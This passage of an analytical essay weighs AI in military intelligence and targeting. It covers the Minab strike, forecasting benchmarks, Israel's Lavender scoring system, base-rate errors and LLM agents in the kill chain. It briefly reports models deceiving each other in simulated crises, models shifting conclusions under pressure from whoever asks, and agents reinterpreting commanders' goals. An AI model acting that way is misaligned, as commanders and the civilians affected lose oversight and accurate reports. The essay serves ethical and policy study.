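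This comes closest to a real gap. The commander and the procurement official can still answer for relying on a system they knew would sometimes miss things, but nobody can explain this particular omission. A human researcher might also overlook one report in 3,000 without being able to explain why, and most people would call that an honest mistake. But a weakness in the software may affect every assessment it drafts, whereas the researcher's lapse affects only one. Bellaby adds that secrecy hinders both reflection inside an intelligence agency and review from outside, so the workers' families might never get an explanation in either version of the story.

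The strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, looks more like the first version. The coordinates reportedly came from outdated data, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

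Later reports suggest that some people did have reason to recheck the intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The target-development software also contained alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US doctrine makes vetting the intelligence behind a target optional, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it unthinkable. By September the explanation had shifted further. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI alongside old imagery and staffing cuts.

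If these reports are right, AI contributed to the deaths at Minab but left no responsibility gap, because people could have acted on the warnings. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related point that AI can amplify an institution's existing failures and change the conditions in which officers exercise judgment.

### The kind of limit that follows

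The argument supports allowing delegation only under certain conditions. Before a machine-drafted assessment can contribute to a strike, somebody should know how often the system is wrong in comparable circumstances. The person who signs the assessment needs access to the sources, time to read them and the power to refuse. The people who set her workload and bought the system should also answer for those decisions. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog would make part of this a legal requirement by extending the duty to verify targets to the accuracy and reliability of the AI. These conditions also have to apply when software searches for reports, since an analyst cannot weigh a report she was never shown.

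An army that cannot meet the conditions should not delegate the analysis until it can. To justify a permanent ban, someone would have to show that no amount of testing or reorganisation could ever make it fair to hold a person answerable for the assessment. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow shows this for software that only supplies beliefs.

Sparrow also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to reasons, and this demand is harder to satisfy with better testing. A commander who relied on well-tested software could tell the night workers' families that it is right 98 times in 100, but she might be unable to tell them why it picked out their warehouse. If the families are owed a reason that a person actually weighed, neither a good test record nor a minister willing to answer for the assessment will provide it.

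## The argument that some assessments require human judgment

If the commander owes the night workers' families a reason that a person actually weighed, then a person has to weigh it. This is one version of the view that some assessments require human judgment. People who hold this view often conflate three claims: that machines cannot make these judgments well, that people ought to make them even if machines could, and that people who stop making them will lose the ability. Test scores are direct evidence about whether machines can make these judgments well, but they cannot settle who ought to make them.

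### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available information, such as recognising a howitzer in a photograph or forecasting an attack. They define judgment as specifying what is valuable, including how bad each kind of mistake would be. They expect AI to make human judgment more valuable by making prediction cheaper, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

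Analysts use the word "judgment" differently from Goldfarb and Lindsay. Under Directive 203, "an attack within 72 hours is likely" is a judgment, but Goldfarb and Lindsay would call it a prediction. For them, judgment means deciding, for example, how much worse it would be to miss a real attack than to mobilise against an exercise. Much of what analysts write is therefore prediction in this sense, the part of a decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines can help with most.

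They are still cautious about intelligence work. They sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define the goal in advance. Logistics meets both conditions, so they expect armed forces to automate much of it, while strategy meets neither. They place intelligence in between because it has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, and they expect people to spend a lot of effort guiding and auditing the software.

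Assessing an adversary's intentions is mostly prediction, but the data are poor. There are few past cases of an army massing guns at a given border, and fewer with a record of why. The enemy general may not have decided what to do, in which case there is no intention to discover yet. The analyst then has to predict his decision, which may depend on what her own side does next.

A doubtful human source raises questions of both fact and value. Analysts have to judge whether the informant lied about the guns being under repair, and then how much to risk on his word. The second judgment depends on values because trusting a liar and ignoring an honest man do different kinds of harm.

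Deception corrupts the data. An enemy who learns that software counts long-barrelled vehicles can park wooden decoys at the edge of a forest. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect shrewd adversaries to respond this way, by changing a problem once AI gets good at solving it.

These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that software must do worse than people, because human analysts have the same shortage of precedents and face the same decoys, such as wooden guns.

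### What current models can do

Forecasting tournaments offer weaker evidence for the need for human judgment than they did in the second quarter of 2025. At that time, a team of AI programs trailed a team of professional forecasters by about 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

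The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026, with several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment, the company behind many superforecasters' published predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem because people and programs competed in the same season. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he wrote that it could not compete with them on political questions.

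Questions in forecasting tournaments are easier than an analyst's in some ways. Somebody else has already decided what to ask and how to determine the answer, and usually nobody is planting evidence to mislead the forecasters.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on a task closer to staff work. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which is developing planning software for the US military. Each model read a packet of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a plan. Some reports in the packets were unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements across ten such crises, and another model graded the briefs against them.

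The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 percent of requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer something no document stated. In one scenario, American forces protect civilians from the Cuban government. Claude Opus 5 included all the facts, listing the regime's weaknesses in one section and calling for the release of evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

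About six in ten failures were omissions, which a reader may find hard to notice because they don't make any sentence in the brief wrong. The models did especially badly at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, meeting 31 percent of those requirements. They also introduced errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, they fell into 44 percent of the traps that the planners had identified.

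However, these scores don't show that people would do better. The planners wrote no briefs themselves, so nobody knows what a human staff would have scored, and the four who graded a sample agreed only moderately. The models also lost points because of the 3,000-word limit. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation that followed real analysts' work from sorting 488 articles to drafting a report. The evaluation found that models' scores on easier, structured tests did not predict how well they did such work.

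The war with Iran allowed researchers to test how well models read intentions, because the models could not have memorised its course. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave models only the news available at each of eleven moments and asked 42 questions about what would follow. On February 27, the day before the strikes, the models generally assessed that war was close. But when asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress at the Geneva talks and treated the military build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the diplomatic path much less likely. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous political signals. The study covers one war and a small set of questions, and Li and colleagues do not treat it as a conventional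 benchmark.

Language models can at least produce detailed reasoning about what an opponent believes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about how the other side would interpret their signals. But their opponents were also language models, so the games are weak evidence that software can tell what a human general is thinking.

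Both machines and people are less accurate at detecting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that classified statements as true or false. Their average accuracy was about 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and large language models had not raised it. People without special methods often do little better than chance. They also tend to believe what they hear, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), though structured techniques raise their accuracy to around 70 percent.

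An accuracy of 74 percent would be of limited use with informants. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie, and the software is equally accurate with lies and truths. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 74 of the 100 lies but also 234 of the 900 true statements, so roughly three in four of the statements it flagged would be true. The research also may not apply to informants. Over 40 percent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues examined used fake reviews, and only about 12 percent used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. An analyst would consider not only the informant's words but also his access, his motives and whether he had been right before.

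Another weakness is that pressure from the person asking can change a model's conclusion, as pressure from superiors can change a human analyst's. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, among fourteen leading models tested, those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different one. A commander who asks for evidence that an attack is coming may therefore get a more alarming answer than one who asks what the enemy's guns are doing.

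The general claim that machines cannot make analytic judgments well is no longer tenable for forecasting. It is more plausible for inferring conclusions that no document states and for noticing what is missing, though even that is uncertain without a human comparison. These weaknesses justify testing and supervision, and perhaps temporarily excluding AI from some tasks. They are a weak reason to exclude it permanently, because the forecasting gap narrowed so much in a single year.

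### Four questions about a strike

The claim that people ought to make certain judgments does not depend on these scores. It resembles Pfaff's worry about the courtroom machine, whose verdict might be correct and still seem wrong to impose. A proportionality assessment is a good test of the claim because it combines questions of fact and value. The commander considering a strike on the headquarters in the four-storey building has to answer four questions.

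| Question | Kind | What evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the building? | Factual | Whether the families are at home |
| How many civilians would die? | Factual | The likely number, given the weapon and the structure |
| What is the military advantage worth? | Evaluative | How long the enemy would be disorganised, but not how much that matters |
| Would the deaths be excessive? | Evaluative | What the other three answers are, but not how to weigh them |

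Suppose the two families total nine people, and engineers expect the bomb to kill six of them if they are at home. Losing the headquarters would disorganise the enemy for two days. Two officers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether disorganising the enemy for two days is worth six lives, and more drone video would not resolve their disagreement.

Software could learn from past strikes how commanders usually decided such cases and predict their decision in this one. That would still be prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. It would show how many deaths commanders have tolerated, which is different from how many they should tolerate.

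Facts are harder to separate from value judgments when the software also chooses the categories. "Who is in the building?" has a purely factual answer only after somebody has decided who counts as a civilian. A detector with only two labels, "fighter" and "civilian", has to apply one of them to a headquarters cook and one to a fifteen-year-old who carries messages for the staff. If it labels both as fighters, the estimate of civilian deaths may fall by two, although nobody has argued that the law or the commander should count them that way.

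The confidence threshold can have a larger effect. If each of the twenty flats on a street has a 30 percent chance of containing a family of four, software that reports a flat as occupied only when the probability exceeds 50 percent will report no occupied flats. Yet if the probabilities are accurate, the expected number is six occupied flats, or 24 people. "No occupied flats detected" looks like a fact to the commander who reads it, but it depends on a value judgment about where to set the threshold.

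The division between the four questions can still hold if people make those choices openly. Military lawyers can define the categories, and the software can give the commander the expected number of people and a range, instead of a list of flats that passed a threshold. This is harder with a language model. It may write that a building "appears largely unoccupied" when a family is still inside, and there may be no threshold for anyone to inspect.

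Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tried to measure such hidden differences between models. Three language models chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. The civilian deaths associated with their choices averaged 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 also selected 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, against 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, tolerance for harm rose as the crises went on. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The figures are weak evidence about the software now in use, because much stronger models have replaced all three and the figures come from simulated targeting decisions, not casualty estimates. But they show that an army could change its tolerance for civilian deaths just by changing supplier.

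People could try to make the value judgments in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if people can define exactly when an action is appropriate, one act of human judgment can govern many cases. For instance, a government might decide that destroying a brigade headquarters never justifies more than five expected civilian deaths, and software could apply that limit. The limit would work as a ceiling but less well as permission to kill up to five civilians, because the headquarters matters more on the eve of an attack than in the week before a ceasefire.

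Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think such judgments cannot be reduced to rules at all. They cite cases of "naked soldiers", enemies who are lawful targets but are bathing or sitting in the sun when an attacker finds them. Software may identify such a soldier correctly but miss what would make a person hesitate to shoot him. Wood and Rebera contend that this sensitivity belongs to people with good character and experience, and that engineers could program it if anyone could write it down as rules.

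That argument is weaker than it seems, because it can be possible to imitate a judgment that nobody can codify. Engineers do not write rules for a language model's answers. The model learns patterns from examples, and nobody could state many of those patterns as rules. Researchers could test whether a model would detect the bathing soldier, so this is another question about ability.

A better reason to leave the evaluative questions to people is that somebody needs the authority to answer them. If a commander decides that six deaths are acceptable, her superiors can ask why, and they can overrule or dismiss her. The families can learn what she weighed their relatives' lives against. A critic could reply that commanders vary as much as models do, and that software applying one standard everywhere might treat families more equally. Even if it did, somebody would still have to choose the standard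 and should be able to defend it. Because this reason would hold even if a model's answers were excellent, it supports a permanent rule against letting software decide what an advantage is worth or which deaths are excessive. Software could still help count the people in the building.

### Whether people lose the skill

An army that reserves these questions for people still needs people who can answer them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral skill comes from practice, and that people can lose it when machines take over the occasions for practising, which she calls moral deskilling. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the idea to military staffs in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*.

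Ringquist and Thompson start from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well about it. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. They infer that an officer who accepts the software's recommendation every day forms a habit of accepting it. Under time pressure, a quick and technically correct answer is tempting. She could lose practical wisdom this way even if the software is more accurate than she is and reduces bias. The argument is unusual because it implies that better software may make the problem worse, since she has less reason to work things out for herself when the software is right more often.

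Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose military AI. They note that officers who ignore useful tools may lack prudence, and they want staffs to train with and without the software, partly because staffs may have to fight without it.

Wood and Rebera see the opposite danger. They treat judgment as a resource that runs out during a day's work, as tired or overloaded people begin to miss things. Their example is a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. They think she should avoid opaque systems by default and first look for simpler software or subordinates with time to spare. If those fail, she could hand over part of the intelligence analysis to an opaque system and save her judgment for the decisions that need it most.

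Both arguments can be right, because they concern different periods and sometimes different people. Delegating tonight's analysis to software may leave the commander fresher for tomorrow's decision about the building. But she may have developed her judgment by doing that kind of analysis for years as a junior officer. If software does the work from now on, her successors will not get the same practice.

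There is little evidence on whether AI is deskilling military analysts. Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle and decline to say whether Israeli officers who used AI in Gaza lost any moral skill. Wood and Rebera cite research on deskilling but report no measurements. Experiments on deference to machines usually test whether people accept a particular wrong answer, not whether they could still find the right one alone after years of accepting answers. Deskilling is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs to be tested.

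An intelligence agency could do so without much difficulty. It could give the same reports to analysts who had worked with AI for two years and to similar analysts who had not, have both groups work without it, and ask experienced colleagues to grade the results without knowing who wrote them. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether a gap was growing. It would also supply the human scores that MA-Bench lacks.

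If analysts' skill does decline, the remedy is regular practice, which does not require permanently excluding AI from any task. Agencies could reserve a share of real assessments for analysts to do without AI. But an agency that waits for proof of the decline may have few people left who can teach the work or tell when the software has done it badly.

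## Marking individuals as enemies or threats

Critics most often want to bar AI from using data to decide whether a particular person is a fighter, a terrorist or a security threat. A mistake can get that person killed at home with their family, without a hearing. Analysts used to assess suspects one at a time, but software can now make rough assessments of every resident of a territory at once.

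### How a person gets a score

Scoring software compares everyone with a list of people whom the army already believes to be fighters. Engineers first turn records of calls, movements and payments into features, which are facts a program can count. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit: sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The program works out which features are more common among the people on the list than in the rest of the population, and gives a higher score to anyone who has them. An officer then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a suspect.

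Armies that have a list of known fighters rarely have a matching list of people they know to be harmless. Human Rights Watch thinks Israel's software handles this with positive-unlabelled learning, in which the program has confirmed examples of only one kind and treats everyone else as unknown. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes the same method. Errors are hard to count because a man with a high score and no label may be a fighter nobody had noticed or a civilian who repairs phones, and somebody has to investigate him to find out.

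### A hundred thousand people

Suppose 100,000 people live in a district and 1,000 of them are fighters. A system flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 4,950 other people, so only about 15 percent of the people it flags are fighters. It also misses 100 fighters.

The result is poor, even though both error rates sound tolerable, because the district has 99 times as many other people as fighters, so a small error rate among them wrongly flags many people. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate, and nobody can tell how likely a flagged person is to be a fighter without knowing it. The threshold and any later checks also matter.

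| Change to the example | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| One resident in ten is a fighter | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| A higher threshold catches half the fighters and 0.1% of the others | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| Analysts recheck everyone flagged and are right nine times in ten | 810 | 495 | 62% |

These rates are fictional, and a real system may do far better or worse. But the example shows that a system with an impressive detection rate can still produce a list made up mostly of civilians, which makes its score a terrible reason to bomb anyone. The score is a reasonable guide to whom to investigate, since someone on the list in the example is 15 times as likely to be a fighter as someone picked at random.

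The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the software's, but analysts who look at the same phone records as the software will tend to make the same mistakes. Carefully checking the 5,850 cases, at two hours a person, would also take 11,700 hours, or more than six years of one analyst's work.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, the Israeli army's scoring system, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

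According to these officers, in earlier wars the army targeted only senior commanders in their homes, and officers had to build a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided that it could target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, however junior. It didn't know who most of the junior members were. Lavender rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100, and at its peak it marked 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

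About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let staff adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, enough to check that the voice on the phone was a man's. Wrongly flagged people included police officers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and men using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. When targets ran short, officers lowered the threshold for flagging people. Other software sent an alert when a flagged man came home. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior suspect to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

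Israeli officers reportedly found that 90 percent of the people Lavender flagged were affiliated with Hamas, whereas the system in the fictional district found 90 percent of the fighters. The officers' sample couldn't show how many fighters Lavender had missed. If the officers' figure held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. That is roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, a far lower rate of false alarms than 5 percent.

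The accuracy measured in the sample probably did not hold when officers lowered the threshold, because the people this added to the list resembled known militants less than those already on it. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a loose category, since Hamas ran Gaza's government. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the officers checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification.

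### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify every target. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has also compared Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

In a longer statement (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF adds that a listing in Lavender can't be the only basis for identifying someone as a target. It says an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and a commander then decides on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm for that strike alone. The army told The Washington Post, in a statement the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had if anything reduced harm to civilians.

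Much of the army's account is compatible with the officers' account, because the army mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) relays one possible explanation from *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), that the army may have meant Lavender to store intelligence on persons of interest and its staff may then have used it to validate targets. In the terms used for the four-storey building, the army describes an assistance-only rule and the officers describe delegation.

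The denial that any software predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In February 2023, the head of AI at Sariel's unit presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

### What remains unconfirmed

No outsider has examined Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims about it unless the army opens its systems. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The 20-second check, the 90 percent sample and the figure of 37,000 all rest on the word of Abraham's sources. The last figure counts people marked, not people attacked. Nobody outside the army knows how many people died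 because of unverified Lavender ratings.

The sources also disagree about timing. One said mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists around the end of that period. Another said tens of thousands of marked people went into the tracking software a few weeks later.

In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their later documentary, based on interviews with 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. The documentary strengthens the case that strikes on family homes were policy. It is a weaker check on the claims about Lavender, because Abraham led both the documentary and the earlier reporting on Lavender, and had already published some of the testimony.

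There is also a dispute about how much the software is to blame. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, the cause was people with the wrong rules, not faulty machines. Much of the evidence supports him, since people chose the threshold, the definition of an operative, the 20 seconds and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

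But software changed which rules the army could carry out. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026), an opinion piece in +972, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Without some way to generate names quickly, the army would have had too few officers to find the people covered by an order to kill every junior militant at home.

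### The dignity argument

Even if the software had been right every time, some critics would still object that nobody should die because of a data profile. People often treat two versions of this objection as one.

Reducing people to data points may make it easier to decide to harm them, an effect Human Rights Watch calls "digital dehumanization." Ben Daniel argues the same about Gaza. An officer quoted by Abraham gave this view some support when he said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But he also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so detachment might restrain revenge as well as pity. Establishing which effect is larger would take more evidence than one officer's recollection.

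The dignity argument proper concerns the person who dies:

1. Whether others may kill a person must depend on his own conduct or role.
2. Somebody must therefore judge, from evidence about him, that his conduct or role makes him a lawful target.
3. A score measures only how closely he resembles other people.
4. Killing him because of his score is therefore wrong, even if he turns out to be a fighter.

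The conclusion resembles Pfaff's worry about a machine that convicts defendants correctly, and it would hold however accurate the software became. The obvious objection is that people also kill others because they fit a profile. A gun crew shells a trench without judging any of the conscripts in it. The law of war allows attacks on members of an organised armed group because they are members, as the IDF pointed out in its reply. American drone crews have carried out "signature strikes", which target men because of how they behave, without knowing their names. An analyst may also make the same inference as the software, that a man who keeps changing phones and calls a known commander is probably a fighter.

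Defenders of the argument can answer that a conscript's uniform is evidence about his own role, and that he wears it partly so that others can tell him from a civilian. A new phone has no such meaning, especially in a war in which, as one of Abraham's sources said, Palestinians change phones all the time. This is a good answer, but it is an objection to certain kinds of evidence, whether a person or a machine uses them. It would rule out an analyst who relies on phone habits but not a classifier that recognises a man firing a rocket.

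They can also argue that a person can look past the profile. An officer who reads the file may discover that the suspect gave his phone to his brother last month. But she can do this only if she has the file and the time, and an LLM agent could be told to search for the same kind of contrary evidence. The important question is then whether anyone investigated this particular man.

A defender of the argument might accept the objection and condemn killing people because they fit a profile, whoever does it. That position is consistent, and I see no easy way for the argument to avoid it.

 

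The third premise is also less secure than it looks. Some features may reflect what a man does. For example, fighters change phones to avoid tracking. But other people leave the same traces for other reasons, and the two groups cannot be told apart by the score alone.

The argument therefore supports a permanent rule that nobody may attack a person on resemblance alone, whether a program or an analyst noticed it. This rule fits the law of war, which presumes that people are civilians, as Human Rights Watch points out. An officer who treats a high score as conclusive reverses that presumption for everyone above the threshold. An army could still use scores to decide whom to investigate, as long as the investigation uses other evidence.

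### Inferring belief, loyalty or emotion

Software can also estimate what people believe, which side they favour or how they feel, and this is open to objection even if nobody is killed as a result. Bellaby argues that AI can reveal private information people haven't intentionally shared, and that collecting their posts in bulk undermines their consent and autonomy even when the posts are public.

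Suppose a woman in an occupied town phones her sister across the front line, has stopped buying bread from a baker who supplies the garrison, and reads a banned newspaper. From these facts, a program concludes that she is hostile to the occupation. Somebody could see each of these things, but she had told nobody that she was hostile. If she learns that such programs exist, she may stop phoning her sister, and the army will have restricted her life without ordering her to do anything.

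Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't give the army the right to attack her. Under the IDF's own statement of the law, people can be targeted for belonging to an armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities, but not for sympathy. Sympathy could still get her detained. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people merely for identifying with banned groups.

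Making a program better at reading people's loyalties would not remove the ethical problem, because a perfectly accurate program would intrude on them more. Its accuracy would also be hard to confirm. Soldiers can sometimes confirm that a man is a fighter by capturing him with a weapon, but they have no comparable way to confirm his loyalties. Emotions are similarly hard to verify. A program trained on faces that people have labelled "hostile" learns to reproduce those people's guesses, and a man who sweats at a checkpoint may only be afraid of the soldiers.

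A rule against all such inferences would go too far. Analysts have always tried to work out whether an enemy general is bluffing, and agencies have to judge whether an informant is loyal. The general's intentions matter because he commands an army, and the informant has chosen to deal with the agency. Neither reason applies to the woman in the town. The case for permanently excluding AI is therefore strongest when the task is to infer the beliefs, loyalties or feelings of ordinary residents. Secret police can wrong residents in the same way without software, but they need informers and clerks to do it, and the labor required has usually protected most people from close attention.

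### Analysing a whole population

Scoring requires data on everyone, including people the system never flags. Rehak lists the data Israel could draw on in Gaza: phone locations, video surveillance, messages, payments, drone footage and family relationships. This kind of surveillance searches the whole population for suspects, rather than gathering evidence about someone already suspected, as ordinary surveillance does.

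Police do this too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares Lavender with other state systems, including the IJOP, a platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. The platform draws on sources as remote from policing as second-hand car databases. Combining such records lets an official learn things that no single record contains, and people can't correct mistakes in a file they don't know about.

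The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Israel is a party, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The UN committee that interprets the covenant requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war may change what counts as arbitrary once fighting starts. An army could argue that bulk analysis is the only way to find fighters who live among civilians. The tests of necessity and proportionality restrict bulk analysis without ruling it out, but they are hard to reconcile with keeping files on everyone indefinitely.

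Some bulk analysis does not single out individuals. EMBERS, an American research programme that Bellaby describes, combined tweets, news feeds and restaurant cancellations to forecast changes across whole populations. Bellaby objects to the mass collection behind it, but a forecast of unrest in a city does not identify any resident as a threat.

Bulk data can also help an army spare civilians. In October 2023, after ordering more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, the Israeli army tracked over a million phones to see where residents remained. Its map divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by how much of each block's population had left. Commanders need this information to take the precautions required of them, and a ban on all bulk analysis would deprive them of it. But phone masts locate people only roughly, and many phones were dead because Israel had cut the electricity supply.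 Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area was nearly empty and attack it.

The organisation also found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of a public Israeli military website, apparently posted by mistake. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. The data also listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each block, which a commander would not need to count the people still there. An army that wants to use such a system to protect residents without creating a list of suspects could keep the counts, delete the names, and bar its targeting staff from the underlying phone records.

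## Whether final human approval is enough

Armed forces often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. The Israeli army says this about Lavender, and the approval rule for the four-storey building is based on the same idea. The protection this approval gives depends on what the person can see and how long she has to look.

### What an agent takes over

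Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that human approval comes too late when an LLM agent has already done the data fusion. Her paper, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is about the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

She admits it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. Lattice, a platform from the American defence company Anduril, merges feeds from thousands of sensors into one picture, but she knows of no public evidence that it is built around a language model. She expects agents to take over this work because governments are paying for them. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, then offered a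 $100 million prize for software that lets troops direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an AI agent to find out which. Older fusion software could not help unless engineers had programmed that goal before the mission. An agent can search every feed, detect a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in footage from three cameras, and identify a truck. Davidovic attributes this usefulness to four features, and she thinks each takes something away from the commander.

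The first is initiative, meaning that an agent decides what to collect next and when to consult a person. If the shade of a tree changes a truck's apparent colour, the agent can send another drone, or accept a less certain identification because shade distorted the sensor readings last time. Even if engineers have written a rule for when to consult a person, the language model interprets it. Davidovic says this shifts two kinds of authority to the machine: normative authority, the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority, the right and duty to form the beliefs behind them.

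Agents also interpret the reports they receive. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks. Older software might average the figures or discard one, whereas an agent can treat the mismatch as a clue. This is risky because language models can respond differently to the same input, and it is hard to establish how a model interpreted a set of reports. That makes it harder to say who is responsible if the interpretation was wrong.

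Davidovic's third feature is goal-directed behaviour. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector might divide the order into monitoring the airspace, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then change the priorities when a new aircraft appears on radar. The commander wrote only the original order, and the agent's version of it may come to differ from what she meant.

The last feature is dynamic memory, a running record of what the agent has observed and done. An agent might raise its threat assessment for a quiet area because a similar radar pattern preceded an earlier ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can therefore get different assessments, and she may be unable to tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

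### Her test for human judgment

Davidovic lists four reasons people want human judgment in the kill chain: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. She proposes a minimum standard meant to serve all four, which is that a person's judgment must be a key part of both the explanation of what happened and the justification for it.

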